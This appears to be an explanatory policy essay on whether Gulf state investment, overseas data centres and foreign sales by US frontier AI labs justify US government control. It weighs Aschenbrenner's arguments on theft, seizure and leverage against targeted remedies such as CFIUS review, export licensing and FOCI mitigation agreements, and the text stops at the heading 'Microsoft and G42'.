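# Foreign capital and overseas compute deals as grounds for placing AI labs under state control

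## The dispute and the parties to it

Abu Dhabi, the richest member of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), set up the investment company MGX in 2024. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that MGX owns part of three American companies competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. MGX remained an investor after the stock-market listings that followed. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX bought more Anthropic shares when that company went public in November, and that it also holds shares in SpaceX, the rocket company that merged with xAI earlier in the year.

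American AI companies also help build data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and they sell to customers around the world, including foreign governments. The dispute is over whether such foreign ties give the US government a reason to take control of the companies.

### What a frontier lab needs

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. There are only a handful, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; xAI, Elon Musk's AI venture; and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. To train a model, a lab runs enormous quantities of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a set of computer files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model without having paid to train it.

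Training a model and running it for users both take compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. In *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a primer from the Middle East Institute in Washington, Soliman (2026) contrasts compute with electricity, which every modern state needs but which gives none a strategic edge by itself. Compute is scarce, and its quality varies. State-of-the-art training takes the most advanced chips, packed tightly in very large data centres with a steady supply of power, and few firms or countries can put all of that in one place. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead.

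The second need is electricity. Engineers measure the size of a large data centre by the electricity it draws, and the biggest projects are now a gigawatt or more, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Soliman cites a forecast that by the end of the decade the world's data centres will need more than three times the energy they used in 2023.

Labs also have to commit to paying for chips and buildings well before they know what their next models will earn. Semafor reported that Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute by the middle of 2026, and one investor described the company's position as "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt. Funding rounds have grown with this spending, to $20 billion for xAI, $65 billion for Anthropic and $122 billion for OpenAI. Few private investors can contribute much to rounds of that size, and fewer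 can do so several times in two years.

The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) lists abundant cheap energy and capital from decades of oil and gas surpluses among the Gulf monarchies' main advantages in AI. Soliman adds that a data centre in the region can serve users in Europe, Asia and Africa with little delay because it sits between the three continents. The Gulf governments expect oil to bring them less revenue and influence in the coming decades, and Soliman describes their spending on AI as a hedge against that decline and a bid for bargaining power. Georgia Adamson, a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress, told a Washington audience in May 2026 that these states are trying to make themselves indispensable partners, as Bhakta (2026) reported.

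The US government helped the labs form their ties to the Gulf, and all sides of the dispute have to take that into account. In June 2023 the Biden White House brokered meetings between Sheikh Tahnoon and executives of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). President Trump went further in May 2025. He dropped Biden's framework of chip export controls and, on a tour of the region, agreed to large chip sales.

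### The Gulf bodies and who controls them

Six organizations recur, and they are easy to confuse because several own, fund or direct one another. Mubadala, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) are sovereign funds, which are investment funds that a state owns. MGX, G42 and Humain are companies backed by state money. The table draws on Soliman, Semafor, Phenomenal World and Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*.

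| Body | What it is | Who controls it | Main tie to the frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi technology investor, founded 2024 | Abu Dhabi's leadership; Sheikh Tahnoon is chairman | Shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceX) |
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi sovereign fund | Government of Abu Dhabi | Co-founded MGX; took over Anthropic shares from the failed crypto exchange FTX in 2024 |
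| G42 | Abu Dhabi AI and data-centre group, founded 2018 | Sheikh Tahnoon, with Mubadala among the owners | Co-founded MGX; builds the Abu Dhabi data centre that OpenAI will use |
| QIA | Qatari sovereign fund | State of Qatar | Shares in Anthropic and xAI |
| PIF | Saudi sovereign fund | Saudi state | Backs Humain |
| Humain | Saudi AI company, founded 2025 | Saudi state, through PIF | Shares in xAI (now SpaceX); data centres in Saudi Arabia |

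The Abu Dhabi bodies are the hardest to tell apart. In January 2024 the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, created a council to set the emirate's policy on AI and advanced technology. Two months later the council announced the creation of MGX, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, in a notice preserved as the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Sheikh Tahnoon, the president's brother, chairs both the council and MGX, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX second board meeting*. MGX's founding board, listed in Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms global technology investment company*, also included the head of Mubadala, the chief executive of G42 and the chair of Abu Dhabi's finance department.

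G42's ownership is harder to classify. The Decoder describes the company as under Sheikh Tahnoon's control, while Phenomenal World calls it predominantly state-owned. Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute's *Abu Dhabi Founds AI Investor MGX* (2024) names two shareholders, Mubadala, which bought a stake in 2020, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. These descriptions can all be true, since family and government interests are hard to separate in a monarchy where members of the ruling family hold the main offices of state. Sheikh Tahnoon heads the investor, the builder and the council that sets policy for both. He still held the security post in October 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026).

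MGX no longer invests only Abu Dhabi's money. Its first outside fund closed with $49 billion in commitments, by Varghese's account, and Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX secures $50B for AI investments* reports that the money came from regional sovereign funds and global investors. MGX's investment chief sees little conflict in holding stakes in three rival labs. According to Semafor's *The playbook Abu Dhabi’s MGX uses to get exclusive investment opportunities*, the fund thinks that OpenAI has the advantage with consumers, Anthropic serves businesses, and xAI will win in robotics.

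Saudi Arabia's arrangement is simpler. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman established Humain, a state-owned holding company backed by PIF, in May 2025. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX, and Hancock reports that its holding then converted into SpaceX shares. Qatar has also started a national AI company, Qai, with QIA's backing, but the country's ties to the frontier labs are mainly through QIA itself. Among the smaller holders, Oman's sovereign fund and Kingdom Holding, the investment company of the Saudi prince Alwaleed, both invested in xAI in 2024.

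### Three kinds of tie

Owning shares in a lab, hosting its data centre and buying its product give a foreign state different kinds of power, and American law treats each differently. People on every side of this argument group all three together as "Gulf ties".

A shareholder may gain influence over a lab through any votes and board seats it holds and through the lab's need for further funding. It may also gain information from what the company tells its investors. Soliman writes that these investments give the Gulf states insight into new technologies and "open doors for collaboration and technology transfer". A shareholding does not include a copy of the model weights. How much a particular investor learns or decides depends on the terms of its stake. The US government's main instrument here is investment review, which the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts.

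Data centres on foreign soil raise worries about theft of model weights, seizure or diversion of chips, and attack by a third country. A company that runs a model abroad has to load the weights onto chips there, while the host state controls the land, the power supply and the police, and its courts have jurisdiction over the staff. The largest project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), published on the UAE president's official website, mohamedbinzayed.ae. Phenomenal World reports that Iran bombed Amazon's commercial data centres in the UAE and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel. Washington's leverage over these projects comes from the export licences that companies need to send advanced chips abroad.

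Customers normally receive only the model's answers. The government of Abu Dhabi became a large customer in November 2026, when it signed a series of agreements with OpenAI after the emirate's crown prince met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as The National reported in *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). A sale is risky because the buyer may use the product for purposes such as policing or surveillance, and because the lab may come to depend on the revenue. A customer can also train a rival model on the answers it gets. Investment review and chip licensing were not designed to address these risks, and much of the restraint on customers comes from the lab's own terms of use.

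The categories overlap in some cases. OpenAI has let business customers in the UAE store their data in the country since November 2025. From August 2026 it also offered them "inference residency", meaning that the chips processing their requests are also in the UAE, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi firm named OpenAI partner*. A sale on those terms carries some of the physical risk of a foreign data centre, because a working copy of the model must be in the country to process requests.

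Foreign investors also put money into data centers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes Emirati investment in OpenAI's American sites that matches the investment in the Abu Dhabi cluster. MGX and its partners have also bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator. In these cases the foreign party is an owner, but the data centers are subject to American law, so the risk resembles that of a shareholding.

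Labs differ in how much they rely on foreign capital and overseas compute. Google DeepMind can draw on Alphabet's revenue, so it has less need for direct investment from a Gulf sovereign fund. Google nevertheless opened a group of data centres in Qatar in 2023 and agreed with Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund in 2024 to build an AI hub in the kingdom. A rule aimed at shareholders would therefore have little effect on Google unless it also covered overseas data centres.

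Phenomenal World argues that for about two decades the Gulf supplied American technology companies with credit and equity and got little technology in return. Since 2025, Gulf governments have sought to bring technology infrastructure onto their own territory.

### What state control can mean

State control means any arrangement that gives a government, in this case the American one, the final say over a lab. A Gulf fund with a minority stake is also an arm of a state, but that stake alone does not let it overrule the lab's board. Proposals for American control range from light to complete.

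A veto share, often called a golden share, is one of the lighter forms of state control. The government holds a single special share that lets it block certain decisions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer or the transfer of model weights abroad. It cannot order the company to do anything, and the private owners keep their profits.

A binding contract can give the state power over an AI lab, because the lab accepts enforceable obligations in exchange for something it needs, such as money, chips or electricity. Most government contracts are ordinary purchases and give the state no such power. A contract amounts to state control only if it lets officials make the final decision on major questions, such as whether the lab may release a new model or where it may run one.

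In a compelled merger, the government orders several labs to pool their staff, chips and weights in one body that answers to it. Private investors might keep shares in the new body, but the merged labs would no longer compete with each other. Outright ownership goes furthest, because the state buys or takes a controlling stake, appoints the managers and covers the costs.

Investment review and export licensing fall outside this range because officials rule only on a particular transaction and the lab's managers decide everything else. So does a passive government stake without special rights, which gives the state a share of the profit but no final say. The distinctions matter because an objection to one form of control may not apply to another. For instance, the expense of buying a company worth close to a trillion dollars is an objection to state ownership but hardly to a veto share.

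Three positions divide the debate:

- Foreign ties disqualify private labs: companies that depend on foreign states for money, sites and sales cannot be trusted to put American security first, so the government should have the final say over them.
- Targeted rules are enough: investment review, export licensing and security conditions can deal with each risk where it arises and leave the labs in private hands.
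- The ties serve American interests: Gulf money and energy speed up the American build-out, in Soliman's phrase as "an external accelerator", and draw the region towards American technology and away from China's.

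## The case that foreign ties disqualify private labs

Critics of the labs' dealings in the Gulf often make only part of the case for state control and leave their audience to fill in the rest. In its strongest form the argument has five steps:

1. Frontier labs form close ties with foreign states. They sell them shares, put data centres on their territory and take them on as customers.
2. These ties give a foreign state access to the technology, leverage over the company, or a hostage, meaning a valuable asset that the state or one of its enemies can reach.
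3. Labs will go on forming such ties, because they need enormous amounts of money and electricity and a lab that refuses an offer may lose ground to a rival that accepts.
4. Lesser rules cannot stop this. Officials who review investments or license exports judge one deal at a time, often know less than the company does, and come under pressure to say yes.
5. A government with the final say over the labs could refuse the deals, and would.

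Nobody disputes the first step. A person can also accept the second and third and still want only stricter rules, so the case for state control depends on the last two.

Some critics argue that a lab willing to build in Abu Dhabi has shown how it weighs money against national security, and that it will weigh them the same way in decisions no regulator sees. If they are right, a ban on Gulf deals would not change how the lab makes those other decisions.

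### Theft, seizure and leverage

The second step comes mainly from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024 and who then started an investment firm. In June of that year he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and would far exceed human ability soon afterwards. He called that later stage superintelligence and expected it to decide wars. On that view, the largest data centres are future weapons sites, and which country they are in matters a great deal.

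Aschenbrenner described how a data centre in a Gulf monarchy could harm the United States. The host could steal the model weights and might then ship them to China. Physical access makes theft much easier, because an attacker near the machines can try side-channel attacks, which recover secret data from traces such as a chip's electromagnetic emissions.

The host country could also seize the data center and use its chips to train and run its own AI, most probably when the international race had become tense.

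The third danger is leverage. A lab whose best model runs in Abu Dhabi has a reason to keep the government there content, even if nobody makes a threat. Aschenbrenner compared this with America's dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that was released with the essay, he complained that American companies were giving dictators a seat at the table for no good reason.

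His best-known comparison is with nuclear weapons. He wrote that making chips abroad is like having uranium deposits abroad, while putting the data centre abroad is like building and storing the finished bombs there. He would therefore have left chip plants largely to Japan and South Korea, but he insisted on keeping data centres at home.

The comparison works only if the model in the data centre is something like a bomb. Aschenbrenner granted that it was not yet one in 2024, and that China would gain little by stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. But companies plan these sites years ahead, and he thought the ones under discussion in 2024 might be running superintelligence three to five years later. He also argued that Gulf sites built only to serve users could still be used for training, because reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, uses chips in much the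 same way as answering users does, and an operator can link separate sites later. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checks the essay against events and returns to Aschenbrenner's rhetorical question of whether anyone would have put the Manhattan Project in the Emirates. By the time Dubach wrote, G42 was already building Stargate UAE.

Theft and seizure, as Aschenbrenner described them, both require a data centre within the host country's physical reach, and a foreign shareholder or subscriber doesn't gain that by investing or subscribing. Only leverage also applies to shareholders and customers, and he said much less about how it would work in their case. The hostage in step 2 also requires a site abroad, though the danger may come from a third country, as when Iran, Phenomenal World reports, bombed Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

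### If a quarter of the compute changes hands

Aschenbrenner gave Patel the example of Gulf states hosting 25% of the relevant compute and seizing it. The United States and its allies would keep a 3 to 1 advantage, which Aschenbrenner did not think was much.

Patel asked why the ratio should matter if a country either has enough compute to run the automated researchers needed for very rapid progress, say 100 million of them, or does not. Aschenbrenner replied that if the 75 remaining units run 100 million simulated researchers, the 25 seized units run about 33 million. He thought that many extremely capable scientists might be enough to invent new biological weapons.

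That reply changed the standard from whether a country has more compute than its rival, which it needs to win a race, to whether it has enough to make a weapon of mass destruction. By the same arithmetic, if Gulf states held 10% of the compute and seized it, the ratio would be a comfortable 9 to 1, but they could still run about 11 million simulated researchers. Anyone frightened by what 33 million might invent should probably be frightened by 11 million too. A cap on the Gulf's share would then protect America's lead without removing the danger that Aschenbrenner named.

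He also worried about China. If stolen weights or seized chips reduced America's lead from years to months, the labs would have to move at full speed and would have no time for safety work.

The example rests on several assumptions. The seizing state must have the weights as well as the chips, because the chips need a model to run. Aschenbrenner's scenario does include both stealing the weights and seizing the chips. The state must also keep a very complicated facility running without American engineers, replacement parts or software updates, and the number of simulated researchers must rise in proportion to the number of chips. The 25% figure was also a supposition, and neither man offered it as a forecast.

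### What is known about motive

The third step, that labs will keep making such deals, is a claim about incentives across the industry, but most of the evidence offered for it concerns one company, OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

Aschenbrenner told Patel he had heard from several people that OpenAI's leaders once planned to fund artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, by getting Washington, Beijing and Moscow to bid against one another for it. He acknowledged that the information did not come from his own time at the company and that he had not seen the memo. Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* quotes a statement in which OpenAI disagreed in general terms with his description of its work. The statement, as quoted, did not address the bidding war.

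Better evidence appeared in April 2026, when *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It dealt mainly with whether people close to Altman trusted him, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported. The reporters had spoken to more than a hundred people, according to their radio interview with WNYC Studios, *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

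Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* dates the episode to 2017 and names Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, as the plan's author. After an adviser, Page Hedley, presented ways to avoid an international arms race in AI, Brockman instead proposed that OpenAI could enrich itself by playing world powers against one another. Colleagues came to call this the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the goal as a prisoner's dilemma in which every government would have to fund the company. Governments might all prefer that nobody paid, but each would feel obliged to pay because it would risk going without the technology if only its rivals did. Executives raised the idea with at least one potential donor. Later that month, several employees talked of quitting and the executives dropped the plan, according to the passages of the article that thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI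 #16*.

OpenAI rejects this account. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* quotes the company calling it "ridiculous" and saying that staff had at most "batted around" ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. Brockman says he was not serious. Marantz told WNYC that one of the company's defences was that the discussion had been about giving the technology to other governments, not selling it. These replies do not fit together very well, since Brockman dismisses the idea as unserious while the company describes ideas for international cooperation. *The New Yorker* also had documents from the time and former employees willing to be named. Clark's version calls for some caution because he now works for Anthropic, a direct competitor. Even so, senior people at OpenAI probably discussed the plan in earnest for some weeks. Farrow was clear that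 it was never carried out.

The episode is nearly a decade old, and OpenAI was then a nonprofit. It bears on step 3 mainly because the plan was stopped by some employees threatening to leave, with no law or regulator involved. Hedley thought the risk of losing staff had influenced Altman more than the risk of a war between great powers. Aschenbrenner argued to Patel that this kind of restraint will not last, because lab employees have power only until AI can do their jobs.

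Altman was also asking the US government for money that summer. *The New Yorker* reports that he told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. He promised evidence to one official but never sent it. Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way.

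The other piece of evidence is Altman's search for money to make chips. In February 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he envisioned a joint venture, known as ChipCo, with an investment of $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Many of OpenAI's own employees learned of it from the newspaper. Jan Leike, who led a safety team there, wrote to Altman urging him not to suggest falsely that the safety teams had approved it. Aschenbrenner gave ChipCo as his example when Patel asked which companies were going to the Gulf to raise funds. But Aschenbrenner himself compared chip plants abroad to uranium deposits, not bombs. ChipCo is therefore better evidence of how much foreign money Altman was prepared to seek than of a threat to security.

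If the problem is Altman's character, the natural remedy is to replace him as chief executive. OpenAI's board tried that in November 2023, but he was back within days. Aschenbrenner concluded that the labs' special governance arrangements had collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

If the problem is the incentives, a new chief executive would face the same ones, and the evidence should come from several labs. Some of it does. Farrow told WNYC that raising money in the Middle East had become standard in Silicon Valley, although Altman's plans had drawn more complaints than most. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI after disputes that were partly about safety, also reversed its position on Gulf money. That is stronger evidence than the countries plan, because it suggests that leaders with different views make similar deals.

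### From building at home to taking over

*Situational Awareness* warns about Gulf data centres and predicts that the government will take charge of AI. Aschenbrenner argues for these claims mostly separately, though readers could easily suppose that the first leads to the second.

The warning comes in a chapter on the race to build ever larger data centres, which concludes that the clusters must be located in America or in close democratic allies. To achieve this, Aschenbrenner called for deregulation, including exemptions from federal environmental review and faster permits for power lines, and for the use of natural gas regardless of the companies' climate pledges. American business would build the clusters once officials had "unshackled" it. His plan would not change who owns the labs or give the state a say in how they are managed.

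In a later chapter, on what he called The Project, he predicted that some form of government effort to build AGI would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He presented this primarily as a forecast, though he also thought it was the only sane option. He expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture into which the labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and he did not think the effort had to involve nationalisation. His proposal therefore falls between a binding contract and a compelled merger.

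He gave several reasons, the most important being Chinese espionage. He argued that a private company probably cannot protect its model weights against the full effort of a major intelligence service, and that the government would have to vet and monitor the staff and guard the buildings. He thought security might be a sufficient reason by itself. He also held that no chief executive should have sole command of the most powerful weapon in existence, since democracies put their armed forces under elected governments. He feared that competition would push the labs to cut corners on safety.

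Aschenbrenner argues for a government project and against siting data centres abroad, and either conclusion can be true without the other. His case for a government project applies in full to a lab with no foreign shareholders or customers and all its data centres in Texas, because Chinese spies could still steal from it and its chief executive would still be in sole command. If a lab under a binding Pentagon contract trained its models in Abu Dhabi, his case against foreign siting would apply in full even though the state already controlled the lab.

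He connected them briefly in two places. One of the tasks he gave the government project was to ensure that the great build-out of data centres happened in the United States. In his closing chapter he added that the core infrastructure "must be controlled by America, not some dictator in the Middle East". He did not explain why a law on where data centres are built would fail to achieve this. But he wanted to bring in Britain, Japan and South Korea as partners and offer the peaceful benefits to a wider group that included dictatorships. He also told Patel that he had no objection to the UAE running older models.

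The argument still has to show that narrower rules would fail. Aschenbrenner did say that regulation would be inadequate, but he was talking about managing superintelligence in a crisis, with the situation changing every week. Decisions about where to put data centres are much slower. The sites take years to plan and build, and officials can refuse an export licence before any chips leave the country. Aschenbrenner himself relied on export controls in the interview. When Patel suggested that the Gulf states already had the upper hand, Aschenbrenner answered that the UAE was not competitive on its own, partly because American rules kept Nvidia's chips out.

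He also gave the best reason to doubt such rules. If nobody can reliably tell chips that train models from chips that serve users, a licence that allows only one of these uses will be hard to enforce, and once the building stands in a foreign country the exposure is, in his word, "irreversible". That is a reason to refuse the licence outright, which a government can do without any say over the rest of the lab's business. OpenAI has accepted the principle in its security statement for foreign partnerships, which commits it to keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America, and a statute could make that commitment legally binding.

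### The grounds that others give

Later advocates of a government project have mostly adopted Aschenbrenner's reasons for The Project but not his warning about the Gulf. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of interviews with more than a hundred specialists, including former special forces operators and researchers at the leading labs. Harris and Harris judge that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. They argue for a national project because of this espionage, the difficulty of controlling superintelligence and the need for a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons. They leave open whether the government should nationalise the labs outright or put them under contract.

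In their summary, the foreign dependence that worries Harris and Harris is on suppliers. American data centres contain key components from Chinese factories, which could hide surveillance or sabotage devices, and most of the advanced chips come from Taiwan. They point out that a government project using the same parts would have the same weakness. They come closest to linking location to control when they write that superintelligence must be "built by, secured in, and controlled from America".

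Their most useful evidence for step 4 comes from a former lab researcher, who told them that the government does not really know what is going on inside the labs, and that some labs try to crack down on staff they suspect of talking to officials. An official who cannot find out what a lab has made cannot judge what a foreign partner might take from it, which weakens both investment review and export licensing. Both could work if Congress required the labs to report to the government and admit its inspectors, so an advocate of state control has to show that inspectors would still miss too much.

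The calls for public ownership in 2026 started from concerns other than foreign ties. In May the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in Singapore's *Business Times* for nationalising parts of the industry, in an article whose title was about whether AI is a public good. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, replied that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick attacked Trump supporters for wanting federal ownership stakes in AI companies after years of calling Democrats socialists.

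The critics Farrow described to WNYC, some from the industry and some from national security, do start their argument from Gulf money. They fear that Altman's openly transactional fundraising could leave a dictator with a disproportionate share of the most powerful technology on earth. Marantz added that choosing where to put "a country of geniuses in a data center" is a different matter from taking foreign money for a film. These critics argue the second and third steps with some force. To justify state control, they would also have to show that no rule could keep the money and the data centres within safe limits.

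They would also need the fifth step, that a government in charge would turn the deals down. Aschenbrenner wrote that the country would need a government project whichever administration was in office. That is plausible if the goal is to keep out Chinese spies, which any administration would want to do. But administrations can differ on whether to refuse Gulf deals, and the last two both encouraged them.

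## The case for targeted rules instead of takeover

Supporters of targeted rules accept much of Aschenbrenner's warning, including that Gulf governments have close ties to China, that chips can be diverted, and that a data centre on the Persian Gulf is a military target. But they think that each danger comes from a particular arrangement, such as a board seat or a shipment of chips, and that the government can forbid or change that arrangement without running the company.

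Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, want the United States to work with the Gulf states but to "take care not to over-rely on them". Their main remedy is to make democracies better places to build data centres. They want democracies to speed up permits and grid connections, which in the Carnegie model affect a data centre's value more than electricity prices do, and they want export rules to favour democratic partners. The Biden administration's diffusion rule similarly based a country's access to advanced chips partly on its security relationship with Washington. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a version negotiated with allies would last longer and could include shared security standards for data centres. They also want allied governments to fast-track one another's investments in AI infrastructure. They point out that allies have plenty of capital, with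 Norway's sovereign fund twice the size of Saudi Arabia's.

Other researchers support the Gulf partnerships but would attach many more conditions. Data-centre operators would have to vet suppliers, hire outsiders to attempt break-ins, encrypt stored model weights and identify their largest customers. Congress would appoint a special inspector general, like the one that tracked spending in Afghanistan, who could demand documents from American contractors and their foreign partners. Congress would also let CFIUS, the investment review committee, examine facilities that foreign investors build from scratch, which it can now do mainly near sensitive military sites. These researchers worry most about gradual changes in an investor's own shareholders, partners and staff after approval.

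A related group of writers predicts "soft nationalisation", in which the US government gains control of the labs one power at a time. It might vet staff, restrict customers, set security standards or limit the computing power a lab may use. These writers think the government mostly wants control over uses that affect national security, rather than ownership of the labs. They expect it to take ownership only as a last resort, because of the cost and the lawsuits. Critics reply that a government alarmed enough about superintelligence would find a way around those obstacles. They may be right, but in that case the decision would have little to do with foreign shareholdings.

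The forecast is also a problem for anyone who wants to keep the labs private. If officials had to approve a lab's customers, staff and training runs, the state would already control it. Supporters of targeted rules therefore need to explain where officials' powers would stop growing.

### Matching each harm to a remedy

The table lists six harms that critics attribute to foreign ties, with a narrow remedy for each. FOCI mitigation is the system of safeguards against foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) at companies that do classified work.

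| Harm | Narrow remedy | What existing rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Influence through votes or a board seat | Conditions set by CFIUS; FOCI mitigation | Influence that comes from the lab's need for more money |
| Access to technical secrets | Limits on what an investor may see and whom it may visit | Unclassified know-how, if no review or licence covers it |
| Theft of model weights | Security conditions on foreign data centres | No general federal standard for guarding weights |
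| Seizure of chips | Refusing or limiting export licences | **Not covered once the chips have arrived** |
| Resale of chips to China | Licence conditions, inspections, chips that report their location | Resale that inspectors fail to detect |
| Dependence on foreign revenue | Disclosure, or a cap on one customer's share | **No cap; disclosure only for some defence contractors** |

No American rule can stop a host government from seizing chips on its own territory, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that AI systems need frequent updates to stay competitive. Without the provider's help, a version running in a local data centre would fall behind, which would reduce the long-term value of a seizure. The host could still do a good deal of harm with the model it had.

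The closest thing to a rule on revenue is a disclosure requirement. Companies seeking classified work must state on Standard Form 328 whether they got 5% or more of their revenue from any single foreign person in the last fiscal year, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOD Extends Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence Disclosure Requirements to Unclassified Contracts* (2026). They must also disclose foreign directors, foreign shareholdings of 5% or more, and contracts with foreign persons. Congress could require the same disclosures from every frontier lab. A rule about the influence that investors gain from a lab's need for further funding would be harder to write, because that influence does not depend on the terms of their present stake.

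Washington can already restrict a lab's foreign sales at short notice. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline, as Fortune (2026) reported. The order is good evidence against the claim that the government must control a lab to stop its foreign dealings. But the administration was already feuding with Anthropic, which it had blacklisted in March, so the episode gives little reason to think officials would be as strict with a company they liked.

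### How FOCI mitigation works

The Pentagon has long had to decide how to handle companies with foreign owners that it needs for secret work, and its rules for doing so are the most developed model for targeted rules. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) assesses whether a foreign interest could use its power over the company to reach classified information or disrupt classified contracts. Officials weigh factors including the size of the foreign stake, who ultimately owns it, and whether a foreign government is one of the owners. Under federal regulations published in the eCFR, a company that fails the test is ineligible for classified information until it and the government agree on safeguards.

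DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes five instruments, which take progressively more power from the foreign owner:

1. **Board resolution.** This is for a shareholder without enough votes to elect a director, such as a British national with 10% of the voting stock. The company's board formally commits itself to keeping the shareholder away from classified information. The shareholder keeps its votes.
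2. **Security control agreement.** This is for a shareholder that is entitled to a board seat but does not control the company, such as a Danish corporation with 25%. It keeps its director and its voice in the business. Americans with security clearances join the board as outside directors and sit on a committee that oversees classified and export-controlled work, which the shareholder may not see without authorisation.
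3. **Special security agreement.** This is for a foreign owner that effectively controls the company. It still has one or two directors, but three outside directors outnumber them and monitor its decisions. The committee also sets the notice required for the owner's routine visits, and a formal plan covers its emails and calls with the company. The company may need a government finding that the national interest will not suffer before it can handle the most sensitive categories of information.
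4. **Proxy agreement.** The foreign owner hands its voting rights to three American citizens who have clearances and no previous connection to either company. They run the business independently, and routine visits by the owner end. The owner must still approve a few basic decisions, including a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of a substantial part of the company.
5. **Voting trust.** The terms are almost the same as in a proxy agreement, but the owner also transfers legal title to the three Americans, who act as trustees.

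The special security, proxy and trust agreements expire after five years, and the company has to pass a compliance review every year.

Under the last two instruments, a foreign investor can own an entire company and have almost no say in how it operates. The government does not have to buy the company or appoint its managers, although it does approve the three Americans. This is a strong argument against the view that foreign votes alone justify a takeover. A small stake like those the Gulf funds hold would probably need only one of the lighter instruments, if any.

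FOCI mitigation helps less with the other harms. It protects classified and export-controlled material, and a commercial model's weights may be neither. It also does little about a lab's need for money. Proxy and trust agreements require the company to have enough financing to operate without its foreign owner, which might be difficult for a lab that counted on Gulf investors for its next funding round. The lighter instruments have no such requirement.

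### Whether FOCI rules bind a frontier lab today

These rules apply to companies that hold or seek classified work, not to AI labs as such. They clearly cover SpaceX, which owns xAI. SpaceX states in its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that some of its government contracts require security clearances for its facilities and staff. Federal agencies provided about a fifth of its revenue in 2025. A clearance implies that officials either found no foreign control or accepted safeguards against it, but does not show which.

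In a February 2026 letter to the defence secretary, Democratic senators Warren and Kim (2026) asked whether SpaceX was subject to FOCI mitigation and whether the Pentagon had ever reviewed it. They were responding to reports that SpaceX had Chinese shareholders, and they thought its purchase of xAI made their questions more pressing.

How the system applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google depends on what each does for the government and which part of the company does it. A lab that sold only to businesses and the public would be outside the system, however much of it foreign states owned. The Pentagon said in June, as Fortune reported, that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. When the government pushes a lab out of defence work, it also loses one way to limit the lab's foreign shareholders.

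In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending the system to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million. Contractors would have to keep their ownership information current for the life of the contract and start any required safeguards within 90 days. But the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), generally exempts commercial products and services, which covers most of the AI that labs sell. A senior official, not yet chosen, could lift the exemption for a contract involving sensitive data, systems or processes. The Pentagon acknowledged that the risk comes from who owns a company and not necessarily from what it sells, and by that reasoning the exemption is hard to defend for a frontier lab.

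### Microsoft and G42

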